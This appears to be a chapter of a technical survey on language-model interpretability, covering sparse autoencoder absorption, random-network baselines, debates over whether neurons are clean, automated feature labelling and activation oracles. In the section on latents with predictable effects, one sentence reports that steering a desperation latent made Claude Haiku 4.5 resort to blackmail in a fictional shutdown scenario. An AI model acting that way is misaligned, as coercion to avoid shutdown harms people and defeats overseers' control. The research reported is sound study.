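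In a more damaging kind of splitting, a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it appears to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, a property with a known right answer. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

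This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. Suppose that c in the three-number model is 1 for statements about cities and 0 for all others, so that a true statement about a city has the middle state (1, 1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this state with two latents, a "true" latent of strength √2 and a "city" latent of strength 1, for a total strength of 2.41. A single latent for true statements about cities, with direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, rebuilds the same state with a strength of 1.73. The encoder can turn the "true" latent off for these statements by giving c a negative weight.

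A researcher who found the "true" latent would see it active only on true statements and have no reason to doubt its label. But the latent would miss every true statement about a city. Ablating it would leave the margin for those statements at 2, which could suggest that the model uses some other mechanism for cities, even though *a* determines the answer in every case. This problem is called absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs reduce it. They did much better than BatchTopK on the measure of gaps, which is a measure of absorption.

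### Two training runs, two sets of latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and matched latents across runs by the similarity of their weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other run. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

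The 70% of latents that the runs don't share may still be real features. The model may have more features than an SAE has latents, so that each run finds a different sample. If two SAEs each picked 131,000 features at random from a list of about 440,000, they would share 30% of their picks. Real SAEs favour common features, so the true list would have to be longer. Alternatively, the runs may divide the same activations in different ways. We can't tell which is true from the overlap alone. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing the latents as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

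### Interpretable latents from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same weakness. Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

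In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model write a label for each latent. They scored each label by how well it predicted which passages would activate the latent. The label scores and the usual measures of reconstruction were similar for random and trained models.

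A transformer with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, but its activations still depend on the text. Each token starts with its own vector, and the random layers scramble this information without destroying it. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the token "cat", and the label "the word cat" would predict its activity perfectly. That label is correct, but it describes the input, not anything the model learned in training.

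Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how varied a latent's tokens are. If p(v) is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

A latent that responds only to "cat" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens scores 3 bits. Latents from trained models tended to respond to more varied tokens than those from random models, as expected if they track something more abstract. A score for how well labels predict activity doesn't reveal this difference.

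Random numbers can also replace part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on ordinary models but fixed either the latents' directions or the weights that decide when they are active at random values. These partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
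| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a labelled property with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one property of the output without others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying, because it suggests that even a successful intervention may not depend on having found the right direction. With enough latents to choose from, some will produce the effect a researcher wants. The benchmarks may instead be so easy that they don't separate good latents from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, where they could check recovery directly. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. The share recovered from a real model could be higher or lower.

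### Reasoning latents that detect words

A latent can also reflect the model's activations accurately and still have the wrong name. Researchers usually look for reasoning latents by selecting those that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "therefore", so this method would also select a latent that detected only that word.

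Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether supposed reasoning latents respond to particular tokens rather than to reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with a latent into text that involved no reasoning. Across about 20 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated roughly half to nine-tenths of the latents. For the rest, they had a language model write counterexamples, which included passages without reasoning that activated the latents and rewordings of real reasoning that did not. Steering with the latents hardly changed the models' scores on reasoning benchmarks.

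A latent that detects reasoning might also react to "therefore" in an odd place, so the word-insertion test could wrongly reject it. The rewordings are better evidence, because a latent that tracks reasoning should stay active when only the phrasing changes. These results cover only latents that researchers selected by comparing two kinds of text, as in the probing study where each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark. They don't show that models lack internal features for reasoning.

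### Latents with predictable effects

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, May 2026) describes two latents related to green that standard labelling methods failed to distinguish, although they had different roles. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of MLP blocks at several layers instead of one. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, both latents were active on the same token. Both were most active in passages of computer code about green, and both raised the scores of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

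To find out why, Goel and colleagues looked at which later latents each latent tends to influence. They multiplied the strength of the connection between each pair by a measure of how often the two are active together, so that rarely used connections count for little. The latent with no effect mainly fed latents for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. To test whether this was its role, they asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

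They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent could change the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
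| Those passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later latents it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did hardly better than guessing when it used the passages that activate a latent, which are the usual basis for its label. Even with all the information, it was often wrong. The ten groups contained only latents that looked alike, so this overstates the problem for latents in general, and ten is a small sample. The method did pick out the right latent in a more serious test. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Adding that latent's direction, but not any of the others', made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario where it faced shutdown.

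The hex code prediction is the best response to the random baseline results, because the researchers derived it from the latent's connections before they saw the effect. It also doesn't depend on the latent being the only valid unit. A second SAE might have divided the green latents differently and supported other, equally accurate predictions. Because the latents aren't unique, we can't count them to find how many concepts a model has, or treat a missing latent as a missing concept.

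### The case that neurons were clean all along

All of this assumes that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly mistaken. The essay drew wide attention because Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence for the belief.

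That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together, but the smaller versions instead had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

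The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Nick Cammarata's essay reinterprets the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had originally generated images that activated it as strongly as possible, but such images pick up irrelevant details from common training pictures. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network the way real photographs do, and looked at what suppressed the neuron most. V-shaped outlines, including the pointed faces of foxes and jets of water from fireboats, activated it, while round shapes suppressed it. A group of dog neurons that also carried a signal about cars turned out to detect symmetrical-looking objects facing the camera.

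A label as broad as "V-shaped" could fit many unrelated images after the fact, so it needs a test on new ones. The finding that round shapes have the opposite effect partly meets this need. For the dog neurons, the team also used ablation, and Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car signal.

The most direct test of superposition cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable, and one covered curves that ten separate detectors had handled before. This result may be less decisive than it looks, because only rarely active features overlapped in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. Curves appear in most photographs, so the hypothesis doesn't clearly predict overlap in this layer.

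An earlier study of the same network, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), also points the other way. It applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps between those known from single neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. Someone who shares Cammarata's view could answer that a curve halfway between two detectors activates both a little, and that an SAE with spare latents will give that mixture its own latent. The new detectors would then be another example of feature splitting.

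For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can activate negatively as well as positively, so the audits treat each sign, or pole, separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but both the models and the tools have changed since then.

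The audits count related uses as one use. Cammarata explains neurons that seem to mix topics by saying that they pick up their uses step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a rater who saw only the first and last might call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as one thing. A strict rater and a generous one could therefore look at the same neurons and disagree about whether superposition occurs.

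### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoided part of this problem by studying the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates the neuron. They used the Jacobian lens to turn these vectors into words and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

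This figure isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's because it counts cases rather than poles. A neuron can respond to two unrelated passages for a single reason, for instance because both call for the name "John". Such a neuron is polysemantic by the older criterion, but what it contributes is clear. The result also depends on the lens, which could miss part of a vector that matched no single token or mattered only in a few contexts. The neuron would then look cleaner than it is.

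Shone and Dunlap tested two further objections to neurons. One was that each layer uses its own coordinates, making neurons in different layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The other was that facts are spread over too many neurons to interpret. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion piece, they used neurons as detectors and steering vectors.

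### How many neurons does one token need?

An explanation that contains thousands of neurons is hard to use, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. They traced the neurons responsible for particular behaviours, and about a hundred were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb.

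Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured sparsity across whole texts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each have many small MLP blocks (experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use it, and grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were truly polysemantic.

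*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
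| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have a target of 10 to 150 active latents. The comparison favors SAEs, because an SAE gets its short list by leaving out part of the activation, but it still shows why someone might want a summary of the neurons. The hundred neurons that Arora and colleagues found explain one choice, which is a much smaller task than preserving all of a model's predictions.

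inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that every token passes through. Counting it, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. An expert that receives only a few kinds of token can't respond to the rest, so its neurons look specialised whatever they compute. The researchers did not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied.

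The choice of texts matters as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a researcher posting as testingthewaters asks whether the results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Unexpected behaviour is a main reason for looking inside a model, and neurons or SAE latents that are easy to describe on ordinary text might do something else on these inputs.

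### When SAEs would still be needed

The evidence for clean neurons concerns the MLP blocks, while many SAEs read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that features overlapping everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting for it would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. The stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, and all 36,864 write to a stream of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

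An exact list of what every earlier neuron added to the residual stream would be long, and it would leave out what the attention heads added. An SAE is useful here if its few latents summarise these contributions without losing the information later layers use. Tiwari and colleagues' SAE on Qwen3-8B failed as a summary because it lost most of the information a probe used.

SAEs could also help researchers interpret neurons when there is no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. Suppose two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) across two neurons. There is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are only as many features as neurons, but both neurons respond to both features. A researcher would have to find the two directions to make sense of the activations.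 If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right, such cases are uncommon in MLP blocks. An SAE would then be worth using only if a latent, which stands for a group of neurons, predicted the effect of an intervention on new text better than the individual neurons do.

Both approaches could fail if the effect of a direction changes with its strength. SAEs treat an activation as a sum of features, each of which keeps its meaning when it grows stronger or occurs with others. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments don't show that models ordinarily use directions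 this way. Hewitt also accepts that models contain a surprising amount of linear structure. Even so, the experiments show that a latent's effect at one strength is weak evidence for its effect at another. Templeton and colleagues, for example, tested the addition latent at a strength far outside the range they had observed in the model.

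## How does a language model describe a feature, and how can the description be wrong?

An SAE's latents come without names, and a single SAE in Gemma Scope 2 can have a million of them, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually have a language model do it instead. The model reads a selection of passages on which a neuron or latent is active and writes a short label for what they have in common. The label is a guess, and it can fit the selected passages well without describing what the neuron or latent computes.

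This kind of label also stays the same from text to text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a model to describe one activation at a time.

### From activating passages to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure at OpenAI. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they collected passages that activated it strongly, showed these to GPT-4 along with the activations, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a text, using only the explanation. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

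score = Σ (s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √(Σ (s_t − s̄)² · Σ (a_t − ā)²),

where t runs over the tokens and s̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations. Researchers call this simulation scoring.

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4.

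Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied. To label each latent, they showed 40 short passages, with the activating tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200, and the labels scored about as well as human ones.

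Scoring takes more compute than labelling, so Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler tasks. In detection, a language model is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. A third method uses even less compute, with a small model measuring how similar the label and the passage are in meaning. To check the scores, people rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages.

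| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Similarity in meaning | $50 | 0.32 |

The first three costs are for scoring with Llama 3.1 70B. Simulation would cost $18,700 through a service that doesn't return the probabilities of the tokens in a prompt, because the model would then have to write out a prediction for each token.

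A label can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it covers all the activating passages and many others. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall. According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring favours recall and so tends to score broad labels too highly. Fuzzing can do the same, since a label that names the right token but omits the context can still score well. Such a label does worse on detection, which is why Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

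### Scores that depend on the choice of passages

Suppose a latent is active in 100 passages, and its label correctly describes 40 of them, including the 20 where the latent is most active. The label scores 100% when tested on those 20 passages, 40% on all 100, and 25% on the 80 where the latent is less active.

These figures measure recall. Suppose the label is also true of 160 out of a million passages in which the latent is inactive. Its precision is then 20%, because the latent is active in only 40 of the 200 passages that fit the label. A detection test with 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones would hardly ever include any of the 160. The label would appear to be right about every inactive passage, and its average accuracy over the two groups would be 70%.

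Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern in real latents. Labels written from only the most strongly activating examples were concise and specific, but their accuracy fell quickly on passages where the latent was less active. Labels written from examples of all activation strengths lost less accuracy, though some were too broad to be informative. Testing the labels on only the most strongly activating passages would have hidden this difference.

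Simulation scoring usually tests a label on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activate the feature most strongly, because testing on more text takes a lot of compute. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares 17 ways of scoring labels. On GPT-2 XL, ordinary correlation ranked first, but correlation computed on this mixture ranked fifteenth.

Labels do much worse when they have to work for all latents at once. In a later experiment, EleutherAI used an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, of which about 50 are active on any given token. Llama 3.1 8B predicted from a passage and a latent's label whether the latent was active on the last token. It correctly identified 34% of the active latents when the labels came from the strongest passages, and 42% when they came from passages of all strengths. Using Llama 3.1 70B instead raised the second figure only to 44%, so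 the smaller model's limitations were probably not the main problem.

The model also correctly rejected about 90% of inactive latents, but wrongly accepting the other 10% produced roughly 13,000 false positives for 50 active latents. Even when the model was given only active latents, the strengths it predicted correlated with the real ones at just 0.1 to 0.2. In preliminary tests, replacing the SAE's encoder with predictions from labels almost completely destroyed the language model's performance. Most uses of labels are much less demanding than this test, since a researcher may only want to know roughly what one latent responds to.

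### Patterns that change with the dataset

A label can also depend on where the passages come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each dataset on its own would have led to a different, convincing label for the neuron.

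Two annotators looked for shared patterns in 87 sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets whose sentences most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets whose sentences scored highest along a random direction. Across four datasets, the top sentences for a neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

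Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the cluster at the far end differs between datasets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that pattern, just as good label scores on networks with random weights don't show that the networks have learned anything.

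The study used one activation per sentence from a single layer of BERT, so the problem may be less severe elsewhere. Paulo and colleagues found that label scores differed little whether they used the SAE's own training data or another dataset. However, sets of Quora questions or extracts from novels cover a much narrower range of topics than a broad sample of web text, so labels based on such narrow data need testing on other kinds of text.

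### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them.

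Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels had an F1 score of 0.56 when paired with their own neurons and zero when paired with random ones. The labels were therefore informative, but wrong too often to rely on.

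Huang and colleagues show how a label that is too broad can get a perfect simulation score. In their hypothetical example, a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages reveals the mistake is about 0.5%. Testing the label on equal numbers of passages with "2000" and "2001" would give a precision of 50%.

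Their figures may somewhat understate the labels' accuracy, because any activation above zero counts, however weak. Across the 300 labels, simulation scores had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1). But all the simulation scores were at least 0.8, and such a narrow range makes a relation hard to detect.

Labels can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, so two people could test it and reach different results.

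Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons labelled with a concept affect tasks that depend on it. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They used tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by their labels and scores. On most tasks, swapping these neurons' activations had about the same effect as swapping those of random neurons, though labels about numbers did better than chance.

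The model had more influential neurons that the labels failed to identify. When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons by how selectively they responded to the relevant tokens, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the most selective 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. No single neuron changed the answer on any task, so the test is better evidence about whether labels can guide a researcher to the right group of neurons than about whether any one label is right.

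### What activates a neuron and what it does

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a neuron is active may not describe the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be raising the score of words with a capital letter or counting sentences.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one asking for the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron's activation is negative on both prompts, so it adds the reverse of its fixed vector, and a label based only on its strongest positive activations would miss both cases.

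Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent in Gemma 2 9B. Activating it made the model write words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the passages where it was active. To find more cases like this, they had a language model label latents using the text produced by intervening on them. They scored each label by how much more probability a language model assigned to it after that text than after ordinary output. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test, so a latent that seems impossible to describe from its inputs may still have a clear effect on the output.

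### Descriptions based on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to describe effects directly. VocabProj applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to a latent's direction d:

logits = W_U norm(d).

This is the logit lens applied to a latent instead of an activation. TokenChange sets the latent to a high strength while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which tokens' logits change most on average. In both methods, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

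The two methods can disagree in the three-number model. Suppose one latent has the direction (1, 0, 0) and tracks *a*, and another has the direction (0, 1, 0) and tracks *b*. Both are active on all true statements and no false ones.

| Latent | Label from activating text | Tokens from VocabProj | Tokens from TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks *a* | True statements | None | "True" up, "False" down |
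| Tracks *b* | True statements | "True" up, "False" down | None |

Both labels get a perfect score on every test of when the latents are active. VocabProj picks the wrong latent because it ignores the later layers, which is also why the logit lens reads *b*. TokenChange runs those layers and gets the right answer. In real models, VocabProj did worse in early layers, where more computation follows. But, like other steering methods, TokenChange may push a latent to a strength that the model never produces by itself.

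Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions on about 12,000 latents and neurons from four models. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the latent while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random latents. GPT-4o mini then chose which texts matched the description, where a random guess would be right one time in three.

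Descriptions based on activating passages generally did better on the input test, and those based on output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Choosing the best of several descriptions by simulation score improved results on the input test, but the chosen descriptions still did worse than output-based ones on the output test. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. On Gemma 2, the combination scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best single method.

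One latent was active on text about competition in finance and business, and it made the model more likely to write about war. Together, but not separately, these facts suggest that it promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear connection for 13%. For the rest, the output description was more general or added a different aspect.

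Output-based descriptions are still far from reliable. The best methods passed the output test for about 66% of latents in the residual stream and 45 to 50% in MLP blocks. Output-based descriptions also depend on the vocabulary, so they may fail to describe a latent that tracks a token's position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy.

The output tokens did help with latents that appeared to be dead. The researchers used these tokens to write prompts for 1,850 latents with no known activating text, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP blocks. Most of the successful prompts had only two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one word. This shows that the latents can be active, but gives little evidence of what they do in ordinary text.

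### Agents that experiment before writing a label

A language model that works as an agent can test a label and revise it. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that gathers passages and output tokens, writes examples that should and shouldn't activate a latent, and tries steering with it. This costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the cost of labelling alone in Paulo and colleagues' procedure. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an agent write several competing hypotheses about a latent, then refine and rank them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to separate a neuron's different meanings, and reports that the resulting labels predict its activations better than labels written in a single step.

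Goodfire's November 2026 study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a much stronger test of neuron labels than the 2023 test. Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then gave only the descriptions to another language model for three tests.

| Test | What the language model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
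| Simulation | Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it |
| Input synthesis | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

Detection against random text is the easiest of these tests. If the neuron is rarely active, most of the flagged passages could still be false alarms, as with probes that look for rare kinds of misuse. A harder test would use passages on the same topic that don't activate the neuron.

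The simulation test is more informative than a correlation because it measures whether prediction errors affect the model. But it covers only strong activations, so it has the same problem as testing a label on only the 20 strongest passages out of 100. Tigges and colleagues have a good reason to leave out the weak activations, since removing them has little effect on the model's loss. EleutherAI's experiment also gives some support for leaving them out. When the researchers kept only the strongest 20% of active latents, the KL divergence from the model's original predictions was of the same order of magnitude as when they kept all of them, though they thought the model's performance probably still suffered significantly. A label that covers only strong activations may therefore explain most of what a neuron contributes, but it doesn't show that the neuron is inactive on a certain topic.

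None of the three tests requires a description to name the neuron's effect. In the simulation test, correctly predicting the activation is enough to restore the neuron's contribution, because the neuron's own output vector determines what it contributes. A description of the Llama neuron that listed password cracking and the Gospels could pass without including the word "John". To test the effect, a researcher would have to use the description to predict which words become less likely when the neuron is switched off.

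If text written to match a description activates a neuron more strongly than any known passage, that is good evidence that the neuron responds to something in the description, but not that the description covers everything that activates it. To test an explanation, testingthewaters suggests checking whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

Descriptions can be useful without passing such a test. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple search to choose neurons based on each neuron's top passages, its automated description and the words the Jacobian lens produced from its output vector. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

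## Can a model be trained to put activations into words, and are the words true?

Two methods newer than automated labels train a language model to take particular activations as input and write about them. An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about the activations, while a natural language autoencoder describes them without being given a question.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers rescale the activation v and add it to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

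h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Training requires questions with known answers, which the researchers took from the text that produced the activations. Some questions are about a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, and the rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

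Because the answers come from the text, an oracle can learn to reconstruct nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion. The oracles tested there often gave answers too vague to check, and gave confident but made-up details when prompted to be more specific.

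Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced some of the poor results to the scoring. On questions about whether a model was being sycophantic, an oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But its logits for "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83. They also wrote new training questions about the later part of a model's reasoning, which are hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The resulting oracles were less vague but still often invented details.

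### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions with known answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a piece of text takes the place of the list of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector AR(z). Training minimises

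loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

with every activation scaled to length 1.

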